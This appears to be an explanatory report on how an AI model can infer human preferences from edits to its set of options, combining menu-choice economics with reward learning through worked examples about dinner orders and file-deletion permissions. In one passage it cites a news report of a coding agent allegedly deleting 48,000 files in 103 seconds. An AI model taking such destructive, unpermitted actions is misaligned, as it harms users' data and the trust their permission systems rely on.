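# What an AI should infer when humans restrict or enlarge its set of options

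## What does it mean to choose what another agent may choose from?

People often decide what an AI system may do before it acts. They give it access to some folders but not others, forbid purchases, or remove items from a list. Economists call a set of options from which someone will later choose a *menu*, and since the late 1970s they have studied what an observer can learn about people from the menus they prefer. An AI is in that observer's position when a human edits its menu. The edit is evidence about what the human wants, but people add and remove options for many reasons, some of which have little to do with how good those options are.

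Suppose Ana's AI assistant orders her dinner from a list of dishes that she edits, and she deletes cake. The most obvious explanation is that she dislikes cake, but she may also have deleted it because she loves it, or because she noticed that the assistant adds a dessert whenever a restaurant offers a discount. An assistant that infers the wrong reason will make mistakes later, for instance when Ana asks it to choose something for a birthday.

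The other example is an office assistant, a program that sorts, renames and summarises the documents on someone's computer. It asks for permission to delete files, and the user refuses. Such refusals are common. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners about the AI agents they work with, followed by a survey in which 107 people answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 69.2% said they were less likely to permit file deletion than other actions, and 23.4% said they would never permit it. One interviewee described an agent asking to delete the whole C drive. This person would first ask why the agent wanted something deleted and, even if the reason was good, would rather delete it personally. The interviewee doesn't object to the file being gone, so an agent would be wrong to take the refusal to mean "keep this file".

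### The two stages

In both examples, someone fixes the menu at the *first stage*, and someone chooses an option from it at the *second stage*. This framework goes back to Kreps (1979), who studied people choosing among sets of options from which they would later take a single object, in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. *Temptation* (Lipman and Pesendorfer, 2011), a survey of later work in this framework, uses the example of a person who struggles to control calories to explain why both stages matter. At the table, this person orders rich meals, just as someone who simply enjoys them would. The difference appears only at the first stage, where the struggling eater avoids menus that contain such meals.

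The difference matters to an AI because of *reward learning*. A *reward* is a number for how good an outcome is for the human, and reward learning means inferring that number from what the human does or says, so that the AI can act to raise it. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) interprets many kinds of evidence that researchers have used, from demonstrations to switching a robot off, by assuming that the human's act is approximately the best choice according to the true reward. Milli also describes a dieter whose behavior is hard to reconcile with that assumption, because he or she hides Oreos at the back of the cabinet but occasionally caves and eats them. A robot that applied the assumption to every act would count the lapses as evidence of what the dieter wants, and might even move the Oreos to the kitchen table to help.

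Software can already infer something from grants and refusals. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 participants which personal data they would let an assistant share, and built a system that predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Without a record of a person's earlier decisions, accuracy was 66.9%, and a record from just one to four earlier queries improved it by 10.8%. The system is accurate enough to spare people some prompts, but it predicts decisions without modelling the reasons for them. Wu and colleagues also found that participants commonly granted too much or too little access, so a perfect prediction would reproduce their mistakes. Milli proved that a model that predicts a person's behaviour better than another model can still be worse for reward learning, which means inferring what the person wants.

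### Who picks from the menu

So far it has been left open who chooses at the second stage, and a great deal depends on it.

In some arrangements the AI chooses on its own judgement. If Ana says nothing on Tuesday evening, the assistant orders whatever it thinks best from the list. In others the human chooses and the AI obeys. If Ana asks for a dish, the assistant orders it as long as it is on the list. Deleting cake from the list then restricts Ana, because the assistant only carries out her choice. How much it restricts her depends on how else she can get cake. She could phone the bakery, but the bother may be enough to stop her, which is also the point of keeping Oreos at the back of a cabinet. The office user who refuses to let the assistant delete files can still drag any file to the bin, and so has restricted only the assistant.

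Economists study this as delegation, in which one party sets the options and another chooses among them. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) considers a principal who determines the set of projects from which an agent with different preferences may choose. The principal can check the project the agent selects but does not know what else was available. The motivating example is a regulator who rules on mergers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a firm could propose either of two mergers. The first brings the firm a profit of 10 and costs consumers 3, for a total of 7. The second brings the firm 5 and benefits consumers by 4, for a total of 9. The regulator wants the higher total, but if it permits every merger with a positive total, the firm will propose the first because it is more profitable. The regulator does better to permit only mergers that leave consumers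 no worse off, because the firm then has to propose the second.

The regulator has therefore forbidden a merger it regards as an improvement, in the hope of getting a better one. If the forbidden merger is the only one on offer, everybody forgoes the 7. Ana might likewise remove a soup she quite likes from the assistant's options if the assistant would otherwise order it every night because it arrives fastest. An AI that assumes every deleted option is bad would wrongly infer that she dislikes the soup.

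Milli's chapter on temptation has one human making both choices, so it belongs with the obedient assistant. But the two arrangements are similar. In a 2008 draft, Armstrong and Vickers say their model also fits one person whose tastes may change and who limits their future choices now. For example, Ana on Sunday can regard her Tuesday-evening self much as a regulator regards a firm.

### Why a larger menu is never worse

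There is a standard way to put a value on a menu, and on that standard Ana's deletion makes no sense. Write u(x) for how good option x is for the person. If that person will choose the best option available, then a menu M is worth as much as its best member:

V(M) = the highest u(x) among all x in M.

Suppose Ana values curry at 5, soup at 3 and cake at 2. The menu of all three is worth 5, and so is the menu without cake. If cake were worth 6 to her, deleting it would lower the menu's value from 6 to 5. Either way, she gains nothing by deleting cake. To prove this in general, let M be any menu and N a larger menu that contains everything in M.

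1. Let b be a best option in M, so that V(M) = u(b).
2. Since b is also in N, V(N) is at least u(b), and therefore V(N) ≥ V(M).

Dean (2017) makes the same point by cases in the lecture slides *Preference for Commitment*. If an added option beats everything already there, the person will take it, and if not, the person will ignore it. So, as Milli notes, the menu containing every option is among the best, whatever the person's tastes.

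Under the model, Ana is indifferent to deleting a dish she would never order, so she might delete it if that took no effort. But opening the list and finding the entry takes some effort, and a person who valued menus by V alone would not bother. The model cannot account for a strict preference for the smaller menu, and people plainly have such preferences.

*Harmful Options*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, defends the intuition behind the proof and then shows how little it covers. An ideal agent offered something worse than what it has can carry on as before. An agent with limited computing power does worse with more options because it has to spend effort evaluating them. A one-line chess program would be invincible if its only legal move were always the winning one. Having to resist an option can also harm people, even if they never take it. One reader of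 the essay replied with a case where an extra option hurts without any weakness of will or wasted effort. A blind choice between a lady and a tiger is better than a blind choice between a lady and two tigers, because the chooser doesn't know which options are bad.

That is roughly Ana's situation when the assistant picks. The works on menus discussed so far have no AI in them that chooses from its own estimate of a person's reward, so the following step is an extension made here and not a result taken from a source. Let û(x) be the assistant's estimate of how good x is for Ana, and let a(M) be the option in M that it estimates to be best. The menu is then worth

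W(M) = u(a(M)),

which is Ana's true value for the assistant's pick. If the assistant ranks dishes as she does, W equals V and a larger menu is still never worse. But suppose that it has the curry and the soup right and puts cake at 6 instead of 2. With cake on the list it orders cake, and Ana gets 2. Without cake it orders curry, and she gets 5. The proof breaks because its second line needs a chooser who will take the better option when it is there. Deleting cake is now worth 3 to Ana, with no temptation anywhere in the story.

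An AI can also misread the menu. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an AI that is given one set of options, interprets it as a possibly different set, and picks the best member of that second set by its own ranking. Asked for the most interesting paper in the economics literature on political polarization, such an AI might return one from a political science journal. Kops and Tsakas assume only that whatever the AI believes to be on a short list, it also believes to be on any longer list containing that list. Under that assumption, a longer list never leads to a worse pick by the AI's ranking, but it can lead to a worse pick by the person's. They also show that all of an AI's recommendations may suit the person even though its preferences differ from theirs, so a long run of good dinners would not prove to Ana that cake is safe on the list.

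### What an edit might mean

A strict wish for a smaller menu needs an explanation from outside the standard model. For a removed option there are four main candidates:

- The option is bad for the human and the AI may not know it, as when Ana dislikes cake and the assistant might order some.
- The human fears temptation, as when Ana expects to want cake on Tuesday night and would rather, on Sunday, that she did not get it.
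- The human distrusts the AI, as when the office user would be glad to lose some old files but expects the assistant to delete the wrong ones too often.
- The limit has an outside cause, such as a law, a cost or a default setting.

Knowing who will pick from a menu narrows down the possible reasons for removing an option from it. If Ana orders through an assistant that only follows her requests, she has no reason to delete cake because she dislikes it, since she could just not ask for it. Distrust gives her no reason either, because the assistant makes no choices. That leaves outside causes and temptation, around which the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer built a theory of menus. If the assistant picks, Ana may also delete cake because she dislikes it or distrusts the assistant's choices. Temptation can still be a reason, because an assistant that learned her tastes from her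 late-night orders may pick what she would have picked when tempted. With most real assistants, both the user and the assistant pick, since the assistant orders on its own until the user interrupts with a request.

The office user could have refused out of general distrust, without any view about these particular files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that a coding agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, and someone who read such a story might well refuse all deletions. The restriction might instead come from the vendor. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a support page for an assistant that works with people's files and applications, the assistant always asks before permanently deleting files, in every approval mode. Anthropic's guide to permissions for its browser assistant lists permanent deletion and purchases among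 the actions the assistant cannot take, so it could not order Ana's dinner, whatever she likes to eat. The vendor set these limits for everyone, so a missing delete option that results from them is not evidence about the user.

For added options the standard model has one explanation of its own, which is that the new option is better than everything already on the menu. Outside it there are others:

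- The human is uncertain about future needs, as when Ana adds a plain broth in case she falls ill, which is the kind of wish that Kreps's theorem describes.
- The human has come to trust the AI with the option, as when the office user permits deletion after months without a mishap.
- The addition is an accident, as when someone clicks "allow" without reading the request.

Careless approvals are common enough to matter. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% of respondents said trust in the tool or its vendor made them more likely to grant a permission, but 20.6% reported approving requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers advise designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. For an AI that learns from such prompts, an approval is probably weaker evidence of what the user wants than a refusal,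 because approving is the quickest way to dismiss the prompt and refusing usually holds up the user's own work.

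## When does removing an option tell an AI that the option is bad?

Reward learning usually assumes that people do roughly what is best by their true reward. Under that assumption, Ana deletes cake from the menu because cake is bad for her. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) turned the assumption into a general recipe for interpreting human behaviour. The paper did not apply the recipe to menus, but that takes only one more step. A deletion can then be good evidence against an option, and an AI can become confident that cake is bad without any account of why Ana bothered to delete it.

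### The recipe

The recipe begins with a list of the things the person could have done. When a robot shows someone two routes and asks which is better, both the robot and the person know what is on the list. More often the list is implicit. Someone who demonstrates how to cross a room could have taken any other path, and someone who presses a robot's off switch could have left it alone. Jeon and colleagues warn that implicit lists are risky because the AI never sees them and may get them wrong.

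Each entry then needs a value. A reward function gives values to what the AI does, not to a button press or a sentence. Jeon and colleagues therefore use a *grounding function*, ψ, which maps each thing the human could do to the AI behaviour that would follow. Pressing the off switch maps to the robot standing still from then on, and leaving it alone maps to the robot carrying on as planned. The instruction "avoid the rug" maps to all the routes that miss the rug, each equally likely.

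Finally, the recipe needs a rule for how well people choose. Write C for the list of things the person could have done and r for the reward. The probability that the person does c is

P(c given r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) ÷ the sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over every c′ in C.

If the AI's behaviour after c is uncertain, the expected reward of that behaviour replaces r(ψ(c)). This is the Boltzmann rule, and β measures how reliably the person makes the better choice. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always making the best choice. When there are only two choices, only the difference in reward between them matters. At β = 1, a person makes the better choice 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3.

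To learn from an act, the AI applies Bayes' theorem. It multiplies the prior probability of each reward function it considers possible by the probability of the act under that function, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

The Boltzmann rule has two justifications, which explain surprising acts differently. Jeon and colleagues suppose that people fall short of the best achievable reward by some average amount, and that the AI knows nothing else about how they choose. The Boltzmann rule is then the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that people choose perfectly but respond to things the observer can't see, which act as random shocks to their preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this approach. If Ana deletes a cake that would have been good for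 her, she made a mistake on the first account and had a private reason on the second. But the formula can only account for private reasons that behave like noise. Fear of temptation doesn't, since it makes people delete the dishes they find hardest to resist.

### From acts to menus

The application to menus that follows is new here and does not come from a source. The things Ana could have done are the menus she could have left her assistant with. A menu isn't a dinner, so it needs grounding, and the natural choice is whatever the assistant would order from it. That gives

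P(M given r) is proportional to exp(β × the expected r of what the AI would pick from M).

The expectation here is Ana's, because she edits the list based on what she thinks the assistant will do with it. The closest published formula is in an appendix by Jeon and colleagues on how people choose between kinds of feedback. It also scores a set of options by the reward the set would lead to, but in that formula the human chooses both the set and the option from it.

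Suppose the list contains salad and cake, and salad is worth 4 to Ana. The assistant thinks cake is equally likely to be bad (worth 1) or good (worth 6). Let β be 1. Ana can either delete cake or leave the list alone.

In the first case, she expects the assistant to pick at random, perhaps because it is new and knows nothing about her. If cake is bad, the full list is worth 2.5 on average and salad alone is worth 4, so she gains 1.5 by deleting cake and does so with probability 0.82. If cake is good, the full list is worth 5, so she loses 1 by deleting cake and does so with probability 0.27. After seeing the deletion, the assistant should raise the probability that cake is bad from 0.50 to 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.27), or 0.75.

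Now suppose she expects the assistant to pick the better dish. If cake is bad, the assistant would order salad from either menu, so both menus are worth 4 and she deletes cake with probability 0.50. If cake is good, deleting it makes the menu worth 2 less to her, so she deletes it with probability 0.12. Her deleting cake therefore raises the probability that it is bad to 0.81.

The table adds two more extreme expectations.

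| What Ana expects the assistant to order from the full list | Chance that she deletes cake if it is bad | Chance that she deletes cake if it is good | Probability that cake is bad, given that she deleted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cake | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| The better dish | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Either dish, at random | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Never cake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The row for the better dish gives a strange result. Ana cares only about reward and trusts the assistant completely, so a larger menu is never worse for her and she gains nothing by deleting an option. The model allows two explanations for why she deleted cake: either cake is bad and she was breaking a tie, or cake is good and she deleted it by mistake. She breaks ties this way half the time, and mistakes that lower her reward by 2 are rare, so the assistant concludes that cake was probably not the best option.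 It is surer of this than it would be if Ana expected a random pick, even though she would then have had a reason to delete a bad cake.

The problem gets worse if editing the list takes effort. Suppose Ana dislikes the effort as much as losing 0.5 of reward. She then deletes cake with probability 0.38 if it is bad and 0.08 if it is good, and the assistant's probability that cake is bad rises to 0.83. The assistant has become more certain of what the deletion means, even though the deletion is now harder to explain. A sensible observer would begin to doubt the model instead, but the assistant can't, because its calculation compares only two possibilities, and in both of them Ana edits only for the sake of reward.

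The assistant can look for signs that the model may be wrong by checking how likely the deletion is under it. Averaged over good and bad cake, the deletion has a probability of 0.54 when Ana expects a random pick, 0.31 when she expects the better dish, and 0.23 when deleting also takes effort. One unlikely deletion proves little, but the model can't explain why someone would prune their list every Sunday.

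The assistant also learns less in the trusting case than the 0.81 might lead one to think. Ana would delete cake half the time whether it was worth 3.9 or minus 100, since the assistant would order salad anyway. The assistant can infer only that cake is probably no better than salad, so cake may still be a good dinner if the restaurant runs out of salad. But when Ana expects the assistant to pick at random, she has a stronger reason to delete cake the worse it is, so the deletion is also evidence of how bad cake is.

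### When the reward reading holds

An AI can soundly infer that a removed option is bad if the human chose to remove it, could have left it available, thought the AI might take it, and was not guarding against anything else.

The last row of the table shows why it matters what the human expected the AI to do. If Ana is sure that the assistant would never order cake, removing that option neither helps nor hurts her, so the assistant learns nothing from its removal. The same is true when an office user buys an assistant to write summaries and, during set-up, denies it permission to delete things, along with a dozen other things it would never have done.

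It is harder for an AI to rule out that the person was guarding against something else, because an edit shows what the person objected to much better than it shows why. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) studies a method closely related to menu editing. If someone drags a robot arm away from a laptop that has a cup beside it, the arm also moves away from the cup, and the robot can't tell which object mattered. In the paper's method, the robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the objects until the motion is acceptable. None of the models tested could learn from the drags that the laptop was the problem, but one learned something close to the truth from edits that moved the laptop. The researchers made all these edits themselves and haven't yet studied how other people would choose between dragging the arm and moving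 the objects.

Ngui and colleagues write that, with the robot's motion fixed, the moved object is the only explanation for the edit. This reasoning can identify which object mattered, but not why the person moved it. Someone might move a laptop because the robot could spill water on it, or because they want to use it. Ana's deletion likewise shows exactly which option she removed, but not why.

The reward reading still works for one other motive, teaching. Ana might delete cake mainly to show the assistant what she likes. Milli compares people who simply act on their preferences with people who act so as to teach them. If walking on the grass is allowed, someone who only wants to get across will use either the grass or the pavement, whereas a teacher will walk on the grass to show that it's allowed. Milli proved that mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher does more harm than the reverse.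 In experiments, assuming that people were simply acting on their preferences worked better even when they were trying to teach. This result probably doesn't carry over to temptation. A teacher who deletes cake wants the AI to conclude that cake is bad, so taking the deletion at face value at least errs in the right direction. Someone who deletes cake because they can't resist it may like it more than anything else on the list.

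### Restrictions that nobody chose

An AI often encounters a set of options without seeing whether anyone has changed it. Jeon and colleagues discuss how a robot might learn from the state in which people have left its environment. If it finds a pristine carpet beside a paved path, it can infer that people have avoided walking on the carpet and that it should too. This inference is reasonable unless the carpet is new, in which case it may be pristine only because no one has had time to walk on it.

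Lists of permissions have the same problem. If an AI isn't permitted to delete files, the user may never have opened the settings, so the vendor's default is still in force and the user may not have chosen anything. Tax law may oblige the company to keep its invoices for years, so the IT department has switched off deletion for everybody. Or the files may be on a read-only disk, where no setting would allow deletion. In the last two cases, the user couldn't have allowed it.

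The formula handles such cases correctly if the AI knows about them. If an outside cause removes cake equally often whether it is good or bad, the probability that cake is bad stays at 0.50. Usually the AI will be unsure whether there was an outside cause. Suppose there is an even chance that the restaurant doesn't make cake, and that otherwise Ana decides whether to list it, expecting a random pick. If cake is missing from the list, the probability that it is bad rises only to 0.59. An assistant that assumed Ana had deleted every missing option would put it at 0.75.

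With coding agents, it can be hard to tell a limit someone chose from one they inherited. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company changed the standard permission mode of its coding agent across four subscription plans. Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* explains that users who had set a different mode in their personal settings keep it, unless another settings file overrides it. The program asks them once whether they want to switch, and those who decline have now decided to keep their old setting. Two people may therefore work under the same rules even though only one has ever thought about those rules. In automated runs where nobody has set a mode, recent versions deny every call that needs approval unless a rule or something similar allows it, so an agent would be wrong to take such a denial as the user's opinion of the file involved.

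Careless approvals are a problem here too, but more for some questions than others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of proposed plans. A user's answer about a plan is therefore probably much closer to the deliberate choice that the recipe assumes.

When the user didn't choose a limit, someone else may have. A vendor that blocks deletion for everyone presumably thinks that deletion by an AI goes badly too often. That is useful information for the AI, even if it reveals nothing about this particular user.

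People make allowances for such limits too, though unevenly. In the experiments in *Young children infer preferences from a single action* (2016), children and adults watched someone take a worse toy instead of a better one. Even three- and four-year-olds tended to infer that the person preferred the worse toy. From about the age of five, children took physical obstacles into account. Adults also allowed for what the person didn't know, but not for whether the better toy belonged to somebody else. A legal ban is more like ownership than like a physical obstacle, so people, and an AI that learns from their judgements, may well overlook it in the same way.

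Limits also become harder to notice the longer they last. In *How barriers become invisible*, Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024) told 133 children aged 5 to 12 about characters who had to pick a toy. In one version, each character was too small to reach the high shelf and took the toy from the low one. Children who met three such characters in a row became less likely to recognise that the shelf explained the choice. Children who first met two characters who could reach both toys were more alert to the third one's limitation. An AI that learns from usage logs could have a similar difficulty, because a default that applies to every user never varies and the logs would not show its effect. Comparing users' behaviour before and after the vendor changes the default would help.

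### Combining a deletion with other evidence

The AI usually has more evidence than a single deletion. Jeon and colleagues combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, assuming that each act depends on the reward but not on the other acts. Suppose the assistant asks Ana whether she prefers salad or cake, and she says salad. Under the Boltzmann rule, she would give that answer with probability 0.95 if cake is bad and 0.12 if it is good. Combining her answer with a deletion made on the assumption that the assistant would pick at random raises the probability that cake is bad to 0.96.

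If Ana says cake, the probability falls to 0.14, and the deletion counts as a slip. Yet both acts could be deliberate, since Ana may love cake and still not want it on the list. A model that includes only reward and noise has to treat one of the two acts as a mistake.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the recipe to model demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the off switch. But *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) argues that for feedback such as demonstrations, the recipe needs a very large and possibly infinite list of things the person could have done. Menus have this problem too, since thirty dishes make more than a billion possible menus. The answer also depends on what is on the list. If Ana could also have deleted the salad and kept the cake, then with a random pick the probability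 that cake is bad is 0.90 instead of 0.75.

Researchers also disagree about what the person's list of options should contain. Jeon and colleagues treat a person who stops a robot as choosing between stopping it and doing nothing. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), the person sees the whole planned route and chooses the best point to stop. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses no list for stops and instead assumes that a stop becomes more likely as the robot's mistakes add up.

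Baur and colleagues also give a practical way to learn one reward function from several kinds of feedback at once, which the 2020 recipe did not. They trained their system on simulated demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, and then made its model of one kind of feedback inaccurate. When that kind was comparisons, ratings or stops, the system kept at least 90% of its performance on the two tasks they highlight, while systems that relied on the affected kind alone lost much more. When it was demonstrations, the system kept only 38% to 50%. This is encouraging for an assistant that misjudges one of Ana's edits but has plenty of other evidence. However, the tests used only extra noise and badly set parameters as errors. Baur and colleagues did not simulate a person who consistently acts for some reason other than reward, and they leave systematic biases in real human feedback to future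 work.

The timing of an intervention can also be informative. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used recordings of 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put shapes into holes. A model that used seven features of the robot's motion was better at predicting when people would step in than the standard Boltzmann model, which used only the motion's efficiency. Timing also helped the researchers infer, from the first instant of a correction, where the person wanted the arm to go, except when they included the very latest corrections. Timing added nothing once they knew where the person had let go. By analogy, a deletion made minutes after a cake arrives probably has more to do with that cake than one made while setting up the app.

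Jeon and colleagues point out that an AI can also learn from the kind of feedback a person chooses to give. In their simulation, a person can either push a robot onto a different path or switch it off. If every possible push leads through lava, the person switches the robot off, and a learner that considers the unused pushes becomes more confident that lava is bad. If a push would work, the person pushes, and the learner can infer from the unused off switch that reaching the goal matters. This learner did better than one that ignored the alternatives, and its advantage grew when people chose the type of feedback more carefully.

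But when people ignored the alternatives, assuming that they had considered them led to badly wrong beliefs and worse behaviour. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to drop this assumption for people who choose their feedback carelessly. Ana, for example, could have told her assistant not to order cake on weekdays. If she knew that and deleted cake anyway, she probably wants it gone at weekends too. But the assistant can't infer anything from the missing instruction if she didn't know she could give one.

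## What does it mean when humans add to an AI's options?

For a month, Ana's list for her assistant has had only soup on it, and today she adds salad. She may not know yet which of the two she will want, perhaps because the weather is changing. An assistant that assumes a menu is worth only as much as its best dish would instead infer that she likes salad better, since she could not otherwise gain from adding it, and would start ordering salad every night.

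Kreps built a theory of *preference for flexibility*, which means strictly preferring a larger menu because one does not yet know what will be best. Someone with this motive can strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. This would be impossible if they valued a menu only by its best option, as is standard, because the best option on the combined menu is already on one of the smaller menus.

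### Kreps's theorem

The theorem concerns a person who can rank every menu made from a finite set of options. It rests on two axioms:

1. More is never worse. If menu A contains everything in menu B, then A is at least as good as B.
2. If adding B to A is worthless, adding B to A together with C is worthless too.

Under the second axiom, if Ana sees no point in adding noodles to a list that has soup, she should see no point in adding them to a list that has soup and salad. This rules out options that are useful only in combination, such as salad dressing, which adds nothing to a list with only soup but is useful once the list has salad. In Kreps's model, the person will later take a single object from the menu, so salad with dressing has to count as its own option.

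An AI's permissions, like the dressing, are often valuable only in combination with other options. Permission to delete files is useful to an office assistant only if it can also open the folder they are in. The theorem applies to permissions only if we treat whole plans as the options, such as "open the folder and delete the old drafts".

Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies both axioms exactly when some finite list of future states, and some number U(x, s) for each option x in each state s, reproduce it through the formula

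V(A) = the sum, over all states s, of the highest U(x, s) among the options x in A.

A state is anything that affects what will be best, such as the weather or Ana's health, and she learns it before she chooses. It takes only a few lines to prove that the formula implies the axioms:

1. Adding options can't lower the best value in any state, so V can't fall. This gives the first axiom.
2. If adding B to A leaves V unchanged, it leaves the best value unchanged in every state, because no state's value can fall to offset a rise in another.
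3. So in every state A already has something at least as good as anything in B. That remains true once C joins A, and B still adds nothing. This gives the second axiom.

The converse, which is harder to prove and more surprising, is that anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks menus as if they had a list of future circumstances in mind, even though the axioms mention only menus. Economists call these circumstances *subjective states* because the observer infers them from the person's choices, without needing to know external facts such as the weather.

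### Finding out what the person expects

Several lists of states may fit what an observer knows if he knows only how Ana ranks menus of dishes. Suppose she prefers any two of soup, salad and broth to any one of them, and all three to any two. The states could be three kinds of day, with a different dish worth 1 to her on each and the others worth nothing. Added up over the three kinds of day, menus of one, two and three dishes are then worth 1, 2 and 3. Or there could be six kinds of day, one for each possible ranking of the dishes, with the best dish worth 2, the next 1 and the last 0. The menus are then worth 6, 10 and 12, which puts them in the same order.

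*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) removed this ambiguity by letting menus contain lotteries as well as sure things. For example, someone might add a coin toss between salad and soup to a list that already has salad and a coin toss between soup and broth. If there are only three kinds of day, the addition doesn't help, because on each of them something already on the list is at least as good. If there are six, it helps whenever Ana ranks soup first, salad second and broth last, because the new toss is then worth 1.5 on average and each of the old options is worth 1.

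Once lotteries identify the states, the number of states measures how uncertain the person is about the future. Dekel and colleagues also showed that the way the states combine indicates whether the person wants flexibility or commitment. A person who wants commitment strictly prefers a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it. In a 2007 corrigendum, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues showed by example that two of the original axioms were too weak for the results that relied on them, and they supplied stronger ones. One of those results concerned the form that adds up values across states, which the rest of this section uses.

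In that form, each state s has a probability μ(s), and a menu is worth

V(A) = the sum, over all states s, of μ(s) × the highest U(x, s) among the options x in A.

Suppose soup is worth 3 to Ana on cold days and salad is worth 2 on warm ones. Each is worth 0 otherwise, and the two kinds of day are equally likely. On average, a list with only soup is worth 1.5, a list with only salad is worth 1, and a list with both is worth 2.5.

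Suppose instead that only a quarter of the days are cold, that soup is worth 6 on those days, and that salad is worth 4/3 on warm days. The three lists are again worth 1.5, 1 and 2.5. The formula multiplies the probability of each state by the values in it, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. Comparing menus, even menus that include lotteries, therefore cannot show whether Ana wants soup on the list because cold days are common or because she values soup highly on cold days.

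An assistant that had to order before knowing the weather could ignore the difference, because its decision would depend on the same products. If it knows the day is cold, the difference can change what it should do. Suppose the only restaurant with soup charges a delivery fee that Ana dislikes as much as losing 4 units of reward. The assistant should pay the fee if soup is worth 6 today, but not if it is worth 3.

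Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, showed how to separate probabilities from stakes by also observing what the person later chooses. If Ana has both dishes on the list and asks for soup on half of all days, half of all days are cold, so soup must be worth 3 on each of them. If she asks for it on a quarter of days, it must be worth 6. Her orders alone would not be enough, since someone who chooses soup half the time may care about it a great deal or hardly at all. But her preferences over menus give the product of probability and stakes, so an observer can divide by the probability found from her orders to get the stakes. Only the unit of measurement and a constant for each state remain undetermined, and neither affects how gains compare across states.

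This works only if what Ana expects on Sunday, when she edits the list, matches what she does during the week. Ahn and Sarver state the match as two conditions:

- If adding an option makes the person strictly better off in advance, the person must sometimes choose it.
- If the person sometimes chooses an added option, and not merely to break a tie, then adding it must have made them strictly better off.

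Ana breaks the second condition if she saw no use for broth on Sunday but asks for it on Thursday, when she has a cold. She hadn't considered that she might get sick, so her not adding an option is only weak evidence that she will never want it. She breaks the first condition if she insists on having options that she never uses. Ahn and Sarver suggest that this may reflect a taste for freedom of choice in itself.

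People seem to use the flexibility they ask for. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Dean and McNeill (2014) let people choose between menus of work contracts for a real task, then observed how hard they worked under those contracts. Forty-eight percent of participants strictly preferred flexibility, and those willing to pay to include an option were also more likely to use it. So an AI can infer that someone who went to some trouble to add an option will probably want it at some point.

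An observer can also separate probabilities from stakes without seeing later choices. In *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, Sadowski (2009) lets people's choice of menu depend on information that the observer can see too. If Ana edits her list after reading the forecast, the assistant can compare what she adds when snow is forecast with what she adds when sun is forecast.

All these methods become less reliable when the person may also fear temptation. Ahn and Sarver rule out temptation by assuming that a larger menu is never worse. Stovall (2018), in *Temptation with uncertain normative preference*, shows that if a person may be both tempted and unsure what is best, we can't identify what they might come to think best from their menu choices alone.

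Ahn and Sarver's method is also harder to apply when an AI chooses for the person, because it needs the person's own choices at the second stage. If the assistant picks Ana's dinner, its order history records its own guesses about her, so it would be learning from itself. It can use only the evenings when she asked for a particular dish.

### When the AI does the picking

The theorems so far don't involve an AI, so the following steps are this report's own. Ana's days are again equally likely to be cold or warm. Soup is worth 3 to her on a cold day, and salad is worth 2 on a warm one. The assistant picks the right dish for the day with probability q, whatever the weather. The wrong dish is worth 0, so the full list is worth 2.5q to her on average.

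The list with only soup is worth 1.5 however badly the assistant judges the weather. Ana should therefore add salad only if 2.5q is at least 1.5, so q must be at least 0.6. If the assistant chose by tossing a coin, the longer list would be worth only 1.25, and she should leave salad off. If she adds it deliberately, the assistant can conclude that she thinks it picks correctly at least 60% of the time.

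This threshold depends on how uncertain Ana is about the weather, as the table shows.

| Chance that a day is cold | Value of soup alone | Value of salad alone | Value of both, if the assistant always picks correctly | Lowest q at which listing both is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.93 |

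If Ana has little idea what the weather will do, she gains from adding salad even if the assistant is mediocre, but if she is nearly sure it will be cold, she has to trust the assistant almost completely to add it. Adding an option therefore reflects both her uncertainty and her trust, and the assistant can't tell how much she trusts it without knowing how uncertain she is. It also learns only how accurate she believes it is, which she may overestimate if she has never watched it work.

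The assistant may also be better at recognising one kind of day than the other. If it is right on 80% of cold days, the longer list is better as long as the assistant is right on at least 30% of warm ones, because mistakes on cold days do more harm.

Ana isn't recommending salad in any of these cases. With even odds of a cold day, an assistant that took the addition as a recommendation and ordered salad every night would give her 1 on average. If it ignored the addition and kept ordering soup, it would give her 1.5. If it checked the weather, it could give her up to 2.5. If it has no idea what the weather is, it should still order soup, as it did before she changed the list.

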